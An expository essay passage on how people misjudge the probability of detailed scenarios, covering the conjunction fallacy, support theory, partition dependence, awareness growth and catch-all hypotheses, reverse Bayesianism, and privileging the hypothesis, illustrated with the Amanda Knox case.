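Experts make this mistake too. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the first group's question covered a suspension for any reason, including an invasion of Poland.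 The invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

Critics have argued that many participants in such experiments understand probability well but read the question differently. Someone who sees both statements about Linda might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case ranking the feminist bank teller higher would be reasonable. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, describes a test that answers this objection. Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 people only one of the two statements each, among others to be ranked, so nobody could compare the two. The feminist bank teller still ranked as more probable, averaging 3.3 against 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 was the most probable. The forecasters' experiment also used separate groups, so this objection doesn't explain its result either.

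Another objection is that the word "and" is ambiguous. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" goes to everyone who is either, and a participant could read "bank tellers and feminists" the same way. Ralph Hertwig, who took this view, ran experiments with Kahneman to resolve their disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The results, published in 2001, varied between experiments. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the work with 1,032 people and a plan registered in advance.

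They asked how many out of 100 people like Linda would fit a given description. Some participants read "bank tellers and are feminists", a phrase that is awkward but rules out the "friends and colleagues" reading. They also asked about James, a rebellious craftsman from a bohemian family, who might be an artist or, less plausibly, a Republican. The table gives the average estimates. Each participant answered for only one row.

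| Description | People like Linda, out of 100 | People like James, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The one that fits (feminists; artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| The one that doesn't (bank tellers; Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

For Linda, adding "feminists" roughly doubled the estimate, and the clearer wording made no difference, so the ambiguity of "and" did not explain the error. But the error did not appear for James, where the estimates for Republican artists were slightly lower than the estimate for Republicans.

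The James result also conflicts with one proposed mechanism. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* reports that the fallacy appears in many populations and tasks, and that people often seem to take a weighted average of the probabilities of the parts when they should multiply them. An average must fall between the numbers averaged. Linda's conjunction, at 18.8, falls between its parts, at 9.9 and 58.4, but James's, at 15.2, is below both of its parts, at 18.4 and 36.2. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* points out that researchers still have no generally accepted explanation. A fitting detail can make a story seem more probable than a shorter version of it, but the effect is less dependable than the fame of the Linda problem suggests.

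### Naming the parts of a possibility

Describing a possibility more fully doesn't always narrow it. "The car has an electrical fault" and "the car has a flat battery, a broken starter or some other electrical fault" cover the same cases, so they should get the same probability, but people tend to give the second a higher one. Psychologists call this kind of fuller description unpacking, and Tversky and Derek Koehler developed support theory in 1994 to explain its effect.

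According to support theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, written s, which reflects how strong the case for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's main assumption is that unpacking a description can increase its support, because it reminds people of overlooked cases or makes them more prominent. Suppose a driver is wondering why a car won't start, and "flat battery" has a support of 4 while "something else" has 6. The driver gives the battery a probability of 4/10, or 40%. A mechanic then replaces "something else" with "a bad starter, a blocked fuel line or something else", which have supports of 3, 3 and 4. The battery's probability drops to 4/14, or 29%, even though the driver has no new evidence about the car.

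When people judge the probability of each item on such a list separately, the total often exceeds 100%. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes a survey in which participants judged the probabilities of competing diagnoses in three medical cases. The totals exceeded 100% in all three cases, whether people answered in words or in numbers. The excess was larger when the list broke "other" down into specific diagnoses.

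*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers an explanation in which people judge a probability by mentally sampling a few cases. Because a small sample is unreliable, they move the result part of the way towards 50%. If someone samples N cases and the strength of the adjustment is α, the average estimate of a true probability P is:

(N × P + α) / (N + 2α)

With N = 10 and α = 1, values chosen here for illustration, a possibility with a probability of 50% gets an average estimate of 50%. If it is split into ten parts with a probability of 5% each, each part gets an average estimate of 12.5%, which adds up to 125%. The formula also predicts that the excess grows with the number of parts, and that it disappears on average when just two options cover every possibility, because one estimate rises as much as the other falls. Experiments have found both patterns.

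The same formula would give an event with a one in a million probability an average estimate of about 8%. That figure is only illustrative, since the experiments mostly concern much larger probabilities. But it shows how just asking people about a very improbable event could make them overestimate its probability, even if they had no wish to believe in it.

Unpacking also has practical limits. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports three studies of travel choices. Breaking a description into its components raised people's estimates of CO₂ emissions, but affected whether they switched from flying to taking the train only indirectly, through their intentions. The third study reproduced the results only when people estimated emissions as a percentage, not in metric tons. An estimate of emissions is not a probability, so these studies extend support theory more than they test it.

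Higher estimates after unpacking aren't always mistakes. If the driver forgot that fuel lines can get blocked, the mechanic's list corrects that oversight. The experiments show that the description affects the judgment, but it takes more information to tell which description led to the better answer.

### Equal shares for the options listed

People who know little about a question often divide the probability equally among the possible answers. Their estimates then depend on how they count the answers, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Rottenstreich demonstrated it in 2003 by changing only the wording of a question. When people are asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they tend to think of two possibilities, that it will or it won't, which pulls their answers towards 1/2. When they are asked how likely it is that the hottest day of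 the week will be Sunday, they think of seven days, which pulls their answers towards 1/7.

Ding and Feldman (2025) summarize the original results in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. Across three such questions, 49% of answers matched an equal share among all the candidates when the wording brought the whole set to mind, compared with 19% when it suggested a yes-or-no choice. Fox and Rottenstreich also checked whether the first wording simply lowers all estimates by asking about the chance that the hottest day would be a weekday. Equal shares among the days give 5/7, or 71%. This time the wording that brought all seven days to mind produced the higher average, 72% against 61%.

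The effect persisted when people had some relevant information. In another experiment, participants read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and judged how likely she was to get an offer. The median answer was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the other wording.

Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans. Their paper was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. The researchers found the effect again for the hottest day, a women's lacrosse title, the weekday question and the job applicant. They found no consistent support for it when they asked which of 30 large companies' shares would rise most, or when they offered a choice between a certain $10 and a bet on one of those shares. Espinosa (2025), summarizing the peer review in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, counts seven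 effects that were in the original direction but smaller, and two indistinguishable from zero.

The bet is the most interesting failure because it was the only study of decisions. It paid $50 if the chosen share did best. On average, it would be worth $25 at a probability of 1/2 but only about $1.67 at 1/30, so anyone who believed the two options were equally likely should have taken it. In the original study, 23% took the bet with the yes-or-no wording and 11% with the other wording. Most people refused either way, so they may not have fully believed the probabilities the wording suggested. A weakness of the replication is that the choice was hypothetical and participants received a fixed payment.

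Partition dependence helps explain why Mortimer is hard to dismiss. "Did Mortimer do it?" has two possible answers, while "Who in Largeville did it?" has a million. Someone with no evidence who splits the probability equally among the answers would put the probability that Mortimer did it at 1/2 for the first question and one in a million for the second. The second split is better here because it gives every inhabitant the same probability, while the first gives Mortimer as much as everyone else combined.

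### What this means for elaborate threats

None of these experiments presented people with an elaborate threat, such as a story about a powerful agent that will punish anyone who disobeys it, but the findings give some reason to expect that people would overestimate the probability of one. To understand such a story, a listener has to assume temporarily that the agent exists and work out what it would do. The agent's motives make the punishment seem to follow naturally, much as the invasion of Poland made the diplomatic crisis seem to follow. The story is also frightening, and people may go over it many times.

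The effect may also be small, or might even go in the opposite direction. An agent very different from a human being may be as hard to picture as the unfamiliar disease, and trying to picture it could make the threat seem less likely. People who vividly imagined a terrorist attack did not rate the risk higher.

The experiments don't show how large the error would be for extremely improbable events. Most participants gave percentages or used scales with only a few points. There is no agreed way to convert a half-point increase in plausibility into odds, and someone who rounds to the nearest percent gives the same answer for one in a thousand as for one in a trillion. Most of these studies could therefore miss an overestimate by a factor of a billion.

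The psychology also does not show that any particular threat is unreal. People may overestimate how likely a scenario is even when it is fairly likely. A listener who learns about these biases learns nothing new about whether the agent exists, only that a story can feel likely for reasons unconnected with its truth. The feeling is therefore poor evidence for the threat, and any case for the threat needs other evidence.

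## What should happen to your probabilities when you think of something new?

Even someone free of these biases has to decide how probable a newly imagined possibility is. Bayes' rule doesn't cover that decision, because it only shifts probability among the hypotheses on a fixed list. A newly imagined suspect has to be added to the list, but the probabilities of the existing suspects already add up to 1.

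Philosophers and economists use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a possibility one had not thought of before. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson apply it both to people who lacked a concept, such as early industrialists who had no notion of a global greenhouse effect, and to people who overlooked something familiar, such as someone who forgets to think about health when choosing a career.

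The Largeville police could have copied every suspect's name from a register, but in most inquiries nobody can list every possibility. When someone thinks of a new one, its probability has to be taken from probability already assigned elsewhere.

### Leaving room for "someone else"

One solution is to set aside some probability in advance for a catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is something not yet on the list. According to *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015), the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all, leaving a smaller catch-all. The philosopher John Earman described this as shaving the new theory off.

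Suppose a detective investigating a murder in a country house gives the butler a probability of 0.5, the cook 0.3 and "someone else" 0.2. The detective then thinks of the gardener. Roughly four people besides the butler and the cook had access to the house, and nothing distinguishes them, so the gardener gets a quarter of the 0.2. The last column of the table shows the common mistake of giving each named suspect a third.

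| Suspect | Before | After thinking of the gardener | Equal shares (a mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Cook | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Gardener | not listed | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Someone else | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |

The equal split changes the odds of butler to cook from 5:3 to even, as if a witness had testified against the cook. It also gives the gardener nearly seven times a fair share of the probability and leaves none for anyone else. This is partition dependence again. Absurdly, the detective could lower the butler's probability to 1% just by listing 98 people besides the butler and the cook.

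### Keeping the old ratios

A detective who forgot to include a catch-all might have given the butler 0.625 and the cook 0.375. The gardener's share would then have to come from those two. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for such cases, under which the ratios among the old possibilities stay fixed. If P is the probability before the new idea and P⁺ the probability after it, then for any two rival hypotheses A and B that were already on the list:

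P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

If the gardener gets 0.2, the butler drops to 0.5 and the cook to 0.3, so the ratio between them is still 5 to 3. The name fits because the rule reverses an ordinary update. If evidence later clears the gardener, Bayes' rule returns the butler to 0.625 and the cook to 0.375.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose between bets. The main one is that a new possibility doesn't change anyone's preference between two bets that pay the same if that possibility is true. For example, one ticket pays £10 if the butler did it, and another pays £16.67 if the cook did it. A detective who thinks the odds are 5 to 3 for the butler over the cook, and who cares only about the average winnings, is indifferent between them. Neither ticket pays anything if the gardener did it, so thinking of the gardener gives the detective no reason to prefer one.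 If the detective stays indifferent, the odds must still be 5 to 3.

The rule doesn't set the gardener's own probability. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't supply the original prior either. But a detective could give the gardener 0.9 and still obey the rule, as long as the butler got 0.0625 and the cook 0.0375. Reverse Bayesianism therefore doesn't stop people from privileging the new hypothesis. A catch-all does limit this, because the gardener's probability can't exceed the 0.2 that the detective set aside.

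### Where the ratios should change

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) gives two counterexamples to the rule. In *The Other Tenant*, a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord hears someone singing in the shower. The guest assigns a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. The guest then realizes that another tenant might live there.

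Before this thought, the guest considered the landlord, Bob and "a tenant" equally probable. If the ratios of the landlord's probability to Bob's and to that of "a tenant" both stay fixed, Bob remains as probable as "a tenant", which leaves no probability for the other tenant. A sensible guest would keep Bob as probable as the landlord and raise the probability of "a tenant", perhaps by giving 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant.

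In *The Other Tails*, someone is about to see a fair ten pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so they give heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. They then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The probabilities of heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and only the probability of "lion" should fall.

The two cases start with the same probabilities, but the guest should preserve the ratio of landlord to Bob, while the person watching the coin should let the corresponding ratio of heads to lion change. No formula that uses only the earlier probabilities can get both right. The difference comes from background knowledge, since more tenants mean more possible singers, but a coin's engraving doesn't affect how it lands.

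Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes even towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, a first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, whereas an old friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead takes these cases to show that theorists need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before they can state a rule for extending beliefs to the new set.

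A new idea can also be evidence about the old ones. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to this person that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow. The cinema's owner is simple-minded and would probably pick something easy, and the person associates easy dialogue with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy. To the possible objection that the person should have worked this out earlier, Steele and Stefánsson reply that the person already had most of what the inference required, and the new idea supplied the rest.

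They suggest that the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses should stay the same when the new idea isn't evidence for one over the other. Thinking of the gardener as a suspect usually has no bearing on whether the butler or the cook is more likely to be guilty. But if the cook's alibi depends on the gardener's word, suspecting the gardener weakens the alibi, so the cook's probability should rise relative to the butler's.

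Economists have loosened the rule as well. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise it in a paper also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, allowing a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) combines the ratio rule with an ordinary update on whatever else the person has learned.

### When thinking is a good reason to change one's mind

All this challenges the claim that imagining a scenario supplies no evidence about the world. In Steele and Stefánsson's most difficult example for that claim, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposedly working late, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for the person's birthday, and the person rightly becomes less sure of the affair.

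Some invented numbers show how large the change can be. Say the person originally gave an affair a 5% probability and an innocent friendship 95%. The person thought a secret visit had a 20% chance of happening if there was an affair but only a 0.1% chance if there wasn't, because no innocent reason for the lie came to mind. Bayes' rule then gives an affair a probability of 91%. But with a birthday coming up, a secret visit between innocent friends might have a 2% chance, which brings the probability of an affair down to 34%. The person has observed nothing new but has corrected a bad estimate. Imagining that the two were secretly rehearsing a puppet show would have been just as easy, but it would barely have changed the 0.1%.

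Evidence can also support a hypothesis that nobody had thought of when the evidence came in. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and 1 in 3,125 for a careless one, so the kitchen looks careless. Then the inspector wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would have made every test positive. If the inspector gives contamination a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and splits the rest equally between a careful and a careless kitchen, the probability of contamination given the five positive tests is about 86%.

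Leaving a hypothesis off the list does the most damage when the ones on it all make the evidence very surprising, as both of the inspector's original hypotheses did. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, give the example of an enormous urn filled according to one of 26 recipes. Under recipe A, every ball carries the letter A except for a single Z among 10¹⁵ balls. Recipes B to Y follow the same pattern with their own letters, and under recipe Z every ball carries a Z. Recipe A has a prior of about a half, and recipe Z about 1 in 67 million. If someone draws a Z, recipe Z becomes almost certain and recipe A falls to about 1 in 30 million. A person who had left out recipe Z as too improbable to matter would still give recipe A a probability of about a half. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that ignoring improbable or unknown theories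 is safe only if some known theory makes the evidence reasonably likely, or if one is certain that no unknown theory explains it.

People sometimes realize that a scenario follows from things they already believe. Say the detective is 60% sure that the murderer personally took a knife from the garden shed, and 90% sure that only the gardener could open the shed. If both beliefs are true, the gardener did it. The chance that at least one is false is at most 40% plus 10%, so the gardener's probability must be at least 50%. A detective who has given the gardener 5% therefore has inconsistent beliefs. Consistency alone doesn't determine which belief to change. The detective could raise the gardener's probability to 50%, or decide that the knife probably came from somewhere else.

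Finding out that a scenario is coherent can help too, but only up to a limit. A scenario can be true only if it is possible, so:

P(scenario, given that it is possible) = P(scenario) / P(it is possible)

If you give a scenario a probability of one in a million and think there is a 10% chance that it is possible at all, learning that it is possible should raise its probability to one in 100,000. If you never doubted that it was possible, its probability should stay the same. Nobody doubted that Mortimer could have walked down the alley with a knife, so working out his route would not make him a stronger suspect.

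A new idea may also show that the catch-all was too small. The detective might realise that the four other people in the house had much stronger motives than first assumed, and raise their combined share from 0.2 to 0.6. This would cut the butler to 0.25 and the cook to 0.15, and triple the gardener's share to 0.15. But the detective might instead raise the catch-all to 0.6 after remembering a chauffeur, a nephew and a dozen house guests. Divided equally among those fourteen people and the gardener, 0.6 gives each of them 0.04, which is less than the gardener's original 0.05.

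An ideal Bayesian reasoner would already have noticed all these connections, so it would never change a probability just by thinking. Real people do, and Mahtani points out that this often seems reasonable, as when a philosopher finally sees how three familiar propositions fit together. Imagining a scenario is still not evidence for it, but it can lead someone to discover a reason they already had the means to find, and that reason justifies changing the probability.

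### Telling a discovery from a description

A practical test is to write down what the thinking turned up, without the story around it, and check whether it fits a rival hypothesis equally well. Suppose the detective imagines the gardener brooding over unpaid wages, creeping in at dusk and hiding the knife in a flowerpot. The account is just as good with the cook and a flour bin, so the detective has only described a way for the gardener to be guilty. But the fact that the knife came from a shed only the gardener could open does not fit the cook equally well. It is a reason to suspect the gardener, even if the detective had known it for days without making the connection.

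It also helps to ask whether your thinking could have counted against the scenario. If the detective works out how long the gardener would have needed to walk from the village, the answer might have cleared him, but a storyteller who would have changed the plot to fit any answer hasn't tested the scenario.

The LessWrong entry *Problem of old evidence* gives an extreme example. A physicist called Dr. Bad competes with Einstein by publishing a "theory of gravity" that just lists every observation ever made of the orbits of celestial bodies. His theory fits the evidence at least as well as Einstein's, so a comparison based only on fit can't reject it. A prior that penalizes complexity can reject it, because the list takes about as many bits to write down as the theory gains by fitting the observations.

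Applying the test properly also means looking into the rivals, which the Largeville detectives neglected during their afternoon of assuming that Mortimer was guilty.

### How large should the catch-all be?

There is no generally accepted way to choose the catch-all's probability. Shimony thought it should not have a number. Wenmackers and Romeijn follow him by giving it an unspecified probability, τ, and multiplying the probabilities of the named hypotheses by 1 − τ. In the country house, the butler gets 0.625 × (1 − τ) and the cook 0.375 × (1 − τ), so the odds between them are 5 to 3 whatever τ is. But the butler's probability is 0.5 if τ is 0.2 and about 0.06 if τ is 0.9. New evidence makes the problem worse, because nobody can work out how likely the evidence would be if the true hypothesis were one that nobody has named.

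*G.A. Barnard* (2015), a blog post, reproduces an exchange between statisticians on this question. Dennis Lindley said that a posterior probability holds only among the hypotheses suggested so far, and that he would bring in any brilliant new one when it came along. Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis would then go from a prior of zero one day to a positive prior the next. Lindley answered that his prior for other hypotheses might be ε, a small positive number.

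Earman worried that if each new theory took its probability from a fixed reserve, later theories would get less and less. If each took half of what remained of a 0.2 catch-all, the first would get 0.1 and the fifth about 0.006, although later theories are not obviously worse. Steele and Stefánsson question whether someone who lacks a grasp of the full range of possibilities can make sense of "none of the above" at all. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all and argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle new ideas without amendment, by treating them as finer distinctions within what a person already considered possible.

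People can often predict that they will think of something new, even though they can't predict what it will be. A detective who has found that the culprit was missing from the first list of suspects in about a third of earlier cases has a reason to set aside about a third of the probability for someone not yet on the list. Karni and Vierø (2016) built a formal model of such expectations.

How much of the catch-all's probability a new hypothesis should take is also unsettled. Shimony, in *Vindication*, argued that a "seriously proposed" hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of winning acceptance, and should be treated better than hypotheses that are frivolous or that no one has suggested. He meant, roughly, a hypothesis that arises in circumstances that have produced good guesses before, so how someone arrived at it counts as a kind of evidence. Aronowitz, in *The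 Problem of New Theories*, also suspects that the right response to a new theory depends partly on where it came from, since people build some theories carefully and hit on others by chance.

There is still no settled general theory. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, wrote that epistemologists lacked a satisfactory account of when and how new possibilities should change people's probabilities. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that even a slight lack of confidence in one's prior can lead to apparent violations of reverse Bayesianism, because a new idea may cause someone to switch to a different prior.

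The probability of a detailed scenario that someone has just made up usually depends much less on the catch-all's total probability than on the number of possibilities inside it. If the catch-all rose from 0.2 to 1 and the possibilities kept their relative shares, each would become five times as probable. A scenario with a million equally good rivals would still have a probability of only about one in a million.

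## When is there good reason to take a hypothesis up?

Someone can single out a one-in-a-million hypothesis without making a mistake in logic, as long as they keep giving it that probability. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *Privileging the Hypothesis*, doubting that the error was really a fallacy and suggesting that singling out such a hypothesis was a bad idea only "because of the biases that humans happen to have". An ideal reasoner could investigate anyone in Largeville, in any order, without becoming biased against them.

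People, unlike ideal reasoners, have limited attention and overreact to evidence that fits the suspect they have in mind. Suppose a detective learns twenty facts about Mortimer that are true of nearly everyone in town, such as that he owns a kitchen knife, and treats each as one bit of evidence against him. The detective would raise the odds of Mortimer's guilt from one in a million to roughly even without having learned anything about the murder.

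Human bias isn't the only problem, though. An unbiased investigator with limited time should also avoid starting with Mortimer if there is a better question to ask. The average information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, in bits, is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the answer is yes. A question that splits the town in half has p = 1/2 and provides one bit. "Did Mortimer do it?" has p = 1/1,000,000 and provides about 0.00002 bits, even if the police can answer it with certainty, because the answer is almost certainly no, which would clear only one person. The investigator would learn nearly 50,000 times as much from a clue that halved the list, such as the murderer's sex.

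A poor list of hypotheses can mislead even a reasoner with no human biases. Another reader gave the example of speech recognition software that matches anything unexpected to the nearest phrase in a fixed set. Yudkowsky also thinks that police who pull Mortimer's name out of a hat violate his rights, whether or not they come to believe he is guilty.

The objection still holds in one case: if the police have no clues, no way of getting any, and nothing to distinguish one inhabitant from another, starting with Mortimer is as reasonable as starting with anyone else.

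### When a proposal is itself evidence

People usually have some reason for the hypotheses they propose, so the fact that someone has proposed one can be evidence for it. The likelihood ratio is:

P(someone proposes it, if it is true) / P(someone proposes it, if it is false)

The table applies this to four statements. The figures for the informant are invented.

| Statement | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
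|---|---|---|---|
| A detective draws Mortimer's name from a hat | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| An informant names Mortimer | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| A stranger says his name is Mark Xu | nearly 1 | about 1 in 20,000,000 | about 20,000,000 |
| Someone says they are not evil | nearly 1 | more than 1 in 2 | less than 2 |

The informant in this example names the murderer in 10% of cases, an innocent person in 50%, and no one in the rest, so five out of six tips are wrong. The tips are still strong evidence because the wrong ones are spread over almost a million innocent people. A tip naming Mortimer raises the probability that he is guilty from one in a million to one in six. So even an unreliable informant can give the police a good reason to consider someone. But if the informant has a grudge against Mortimer and would have named him regardless of who did it, the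 likelihood ratio is one, and the tip, like the hat, provides no evidence against him.

The third row is the earlier example of Mark Xu introducing himself. The fourth comes from *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post. The parody puts the odds that a person is evil at 1 to 10, and estimates that they remain above 1 to 20 after the person denies it. Both speakers make a simple claim about themselves, but evil people would usually deny being evil, while hardly anyone falsely claims to be called Mark Xu.

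Beliefs held by millions of people are harder to assess. Yudkowsky complained about people who spend their time on the Trinity rather than on Allah, Thor or the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody god. One reader replied that the Bible and the Koran each have millions of adherents who say the teachings made them better people, and that this seemed enough to justify considering the gods those books describe. Another wrote that paying attention to what large groups say "is not remotely close to inventing a random idea".

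The second reader is right that a widespread belief differs from a god someone made up this morning, which nobody else would have heard of. The widespread belief has a history, which the truth may have influenced. A third reader mentioned traditions, thousands of years old, about the site of Troy. People who lived near the city knew where it was and could tell their children, so such a tradition is more likely to point to the right place than to any particular wrong one.

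However, the number of believers is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. Most people learn their religion from others, so a million believers are much weaker evidence than a million independent witnesses. Religions that contradict one another have each attracted millions of followers, so a religion can spread widely without being true. A belief's popularity is therefore a good reason to consider it before an invented one, but perhaps only a weak reason to accept it.

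### Testing without believing

A hypothesis can be worth testing even when it is too improbable to believe. A test is worth doing if the probability that the hypothesis is true, multiplied by the benefit of finding out, is greater than the time, effort and money the test takes.

Suppose one baby in 10,000 has a certain disease, and early treatment prevents harm that a hospital values at £500,000. Testing is worth about £50 per baby, so a £5 blood test is worthwhile even though each baby is almost certainly healthy. If the test detects every case but gives a positive result for one healthy baby in 1,000, about ten healthy babies will test positive for each one who is ill, so a baby who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. The doctors should order a more accurate test before treating anyone. They did not need to believe that any particular baby was ill to justify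 the first test.

The same reasoning can justify the DNA database search described earlier, even though the police have no reason to suspect anyone in the database, because each comparison takes very little effort and the search doesn't single anyone out.

Yudkowsky's rule that people must already have evidence before they raise a hypothesis is too strict when the hypothesis can be checked with, say, a £5 blood test. Someone who proposes that test has said what would count against the hypothesis and when the inquiry would end. The rule makes more sense when considering a hypothesis takes a lot of money or effort, or has no clear end. For instance, Yudkowsky objects to people who keep hoping that future evidence will confirm an idea but never present any they already have.

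### Hypotheses that come from the data

Researchers often find hypotheses by exploratory data analysis, which means looking for patterns in data without a particular hypothesis in mind. This is a good way to find ideas worth testing, but researchers need to check the patterns against fresh data.

Suppose a researcher looks for links between 200 foods and a disease, and exactly one of the foods causes it. The statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting the real link and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each harmless food. About ten harmless foods will test positive, so a food that tests positive has only about a 7% chance of being the cause.

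The researcher can test these foods again in a new group of patients. The same test has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16. A food that passes a second time therefore has a 56% chance of being the cause, and one that passes a third time has a 95% chance. Repeating the analysis on the original patients would not help, because the coincidences that produced the false alarms are still in the data.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised a harder case. One scientist finds a pattern only after seeing the data, while another scientist elsewhere had predicted it in advance. The reader asked whether the second scientist can claim that the study confirms the hypothesis if the first can't.

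Both scientists have the same data, so the likelihood ratio for this hypothesis is also the same. But the second scientist's advance prediction may be a sign of a good reason to expect the pattern, in which case the prediction itself is evidence. If the second scientist had chosen the food at random, the two should reach the same conclusion.

Another reader answered that searching data for hypotheses is not inherently wrong if one's priors are consistent. The mistake is to choose the hypothesis with the greatest likelihood ratio instead of the one with the greatest posterior probability. This matches Balding and Donnelly's argument that searching a DNA database doesn't weaken a match. The reader added that people find it hard to work out a prior once they have seen the data. A researcher who has just found a link with garlic can soon think of reasons why garlic might be harmful, and would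 probably have done the same for carrots if the link had been with them.

One objection is that, if this were true, researchers would never need a validation set (data set aside for checking). An ideal reasoner might not need one, but researchers do because they can't specify a prior for every pattern they might find. New data let them test a hypothesis while relying less on their own judgement of how plausible it was.

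### The Amanda Knox case

In November 2007 police in Perugia, Italy, found the body of Meredith Kercher, a 21-year-old British student, in her home. They came to suspect Amanda Knox, a 20-year-old American who rented the room next to hers, and Knox's boyfriend, Raffaele Sollecito. Courts convicted the couple in 2009, acquitted them in 2011, convicted them again in 2014 and finally acquitted them in 2015. In a separate trial in 2008, a court convicted Rudy Guede, who had left a lot of his DNA at the scene.

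Edgardo Giobbi, the lead investigator, said that he first suspected Knox within hours of the murder, when he saw her swivel her hips while putting on shoe covers. According to Mail & Guardian's *Amanda Knox* (2011), he said that investigators had established guilt by observing her reactions during the interrogation, and added, "We don't need to rely on other kinds of investigation."

Duncan (2017), in *What Not to Do When Your Roommate Is Murdered in Italy*, gives Knox's explanation of the shoe-cover incident. An officer had just scolded her for complaining that she was tired, so she sang out "Ta-dah" to seem friendly. Reporters and witnesses also made much of her kissing Sollecito near the house, pulling faces at the police station and buying red underwear, which she needed because police had closed off her home and she had no clean clothes.

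A text message seemed to be more concrete evidence. On the evening of the murder, Knox wrote "Ci vediamo più tardi" to her boss, the bar owner Patrick Lumumba. She meant it as a goodbye, translating the English "See you later" literally. The police read it as an arrangement to meet that night, which would have contradicted her account of staying in with Sollecito. Duncan describes how, after hours of questioning, she signed a statement that accepted their reading.

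All this was weak evidence of murder. An innocent American student could easily have sent that message, and people react to a violent death in many ways. If such behaviour were twice as common among guilty people as among innocent ones, it would raise a suspect's probability of guilt from 1% to about 2%. A serious case would need many more facts like this, all independent of one another.

*The Amanda Knox Test* (2009), a LessWrong post by the user komponisto, applied Yudkowsky's idea to the Knox case soon after the first conviction. It argues that investigators should start with the crime scene and work backwards to a suspect. Starting with someone who seems suspicious and looking for a way that person could have done it privileges the hypothesis, because the number of possible chains of events grows exponentially with each step away from the crime.

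The evidence from Kercher's room led to Guede, whose DNA was on and inside her body and who had left the country. komponisto argued that once Guede's guilt explained the murder, the police had no need to include Knox or Sollecito in their account. They could have had good reason to include the couple if Guede had implicated them, but he did not until long afterwards, and at first he denied that Knox had been in the room. The prosecutor's theory of a drug-fuelled sex game required several people to have taken part in a murder together, but Knox and Sollecito had met only about a week earlier, and it was unclear whether Sollecito had ever met Guede.

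The post also argues that DNA can be much stronger evidence than human intuition about suspicious behaviour. Intuition can at best pick out one person from about a hundred, which takes six or seven bits, while DNA can in principle pick out one person from the whole human species, which takes more than thirty. Komponisto therefore considered asking why Knox had made a three-second phone call to Kercher a distraction from much better evidence.

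Many readers were less certain. LessWrong users who answered a survey before the post gave Knox an average probability of guilt of 35%. Komponisto first put it at about 0.1%, then admitted he had been overconfident and raised it to between 1% and 10%. A follow-up post, *Amanda Knox: post mortem* (2011), collected more than fifty estimates, ranging from zero to 99%. It listed Yudkowsky's as 15%, but he objected that 15% was the level above which people were trusting the authorities far too much. He said his own estimate had been "that's privileging the hypothesis", meaning that he saw no real evidence against Knox and so kept to a very low prior.

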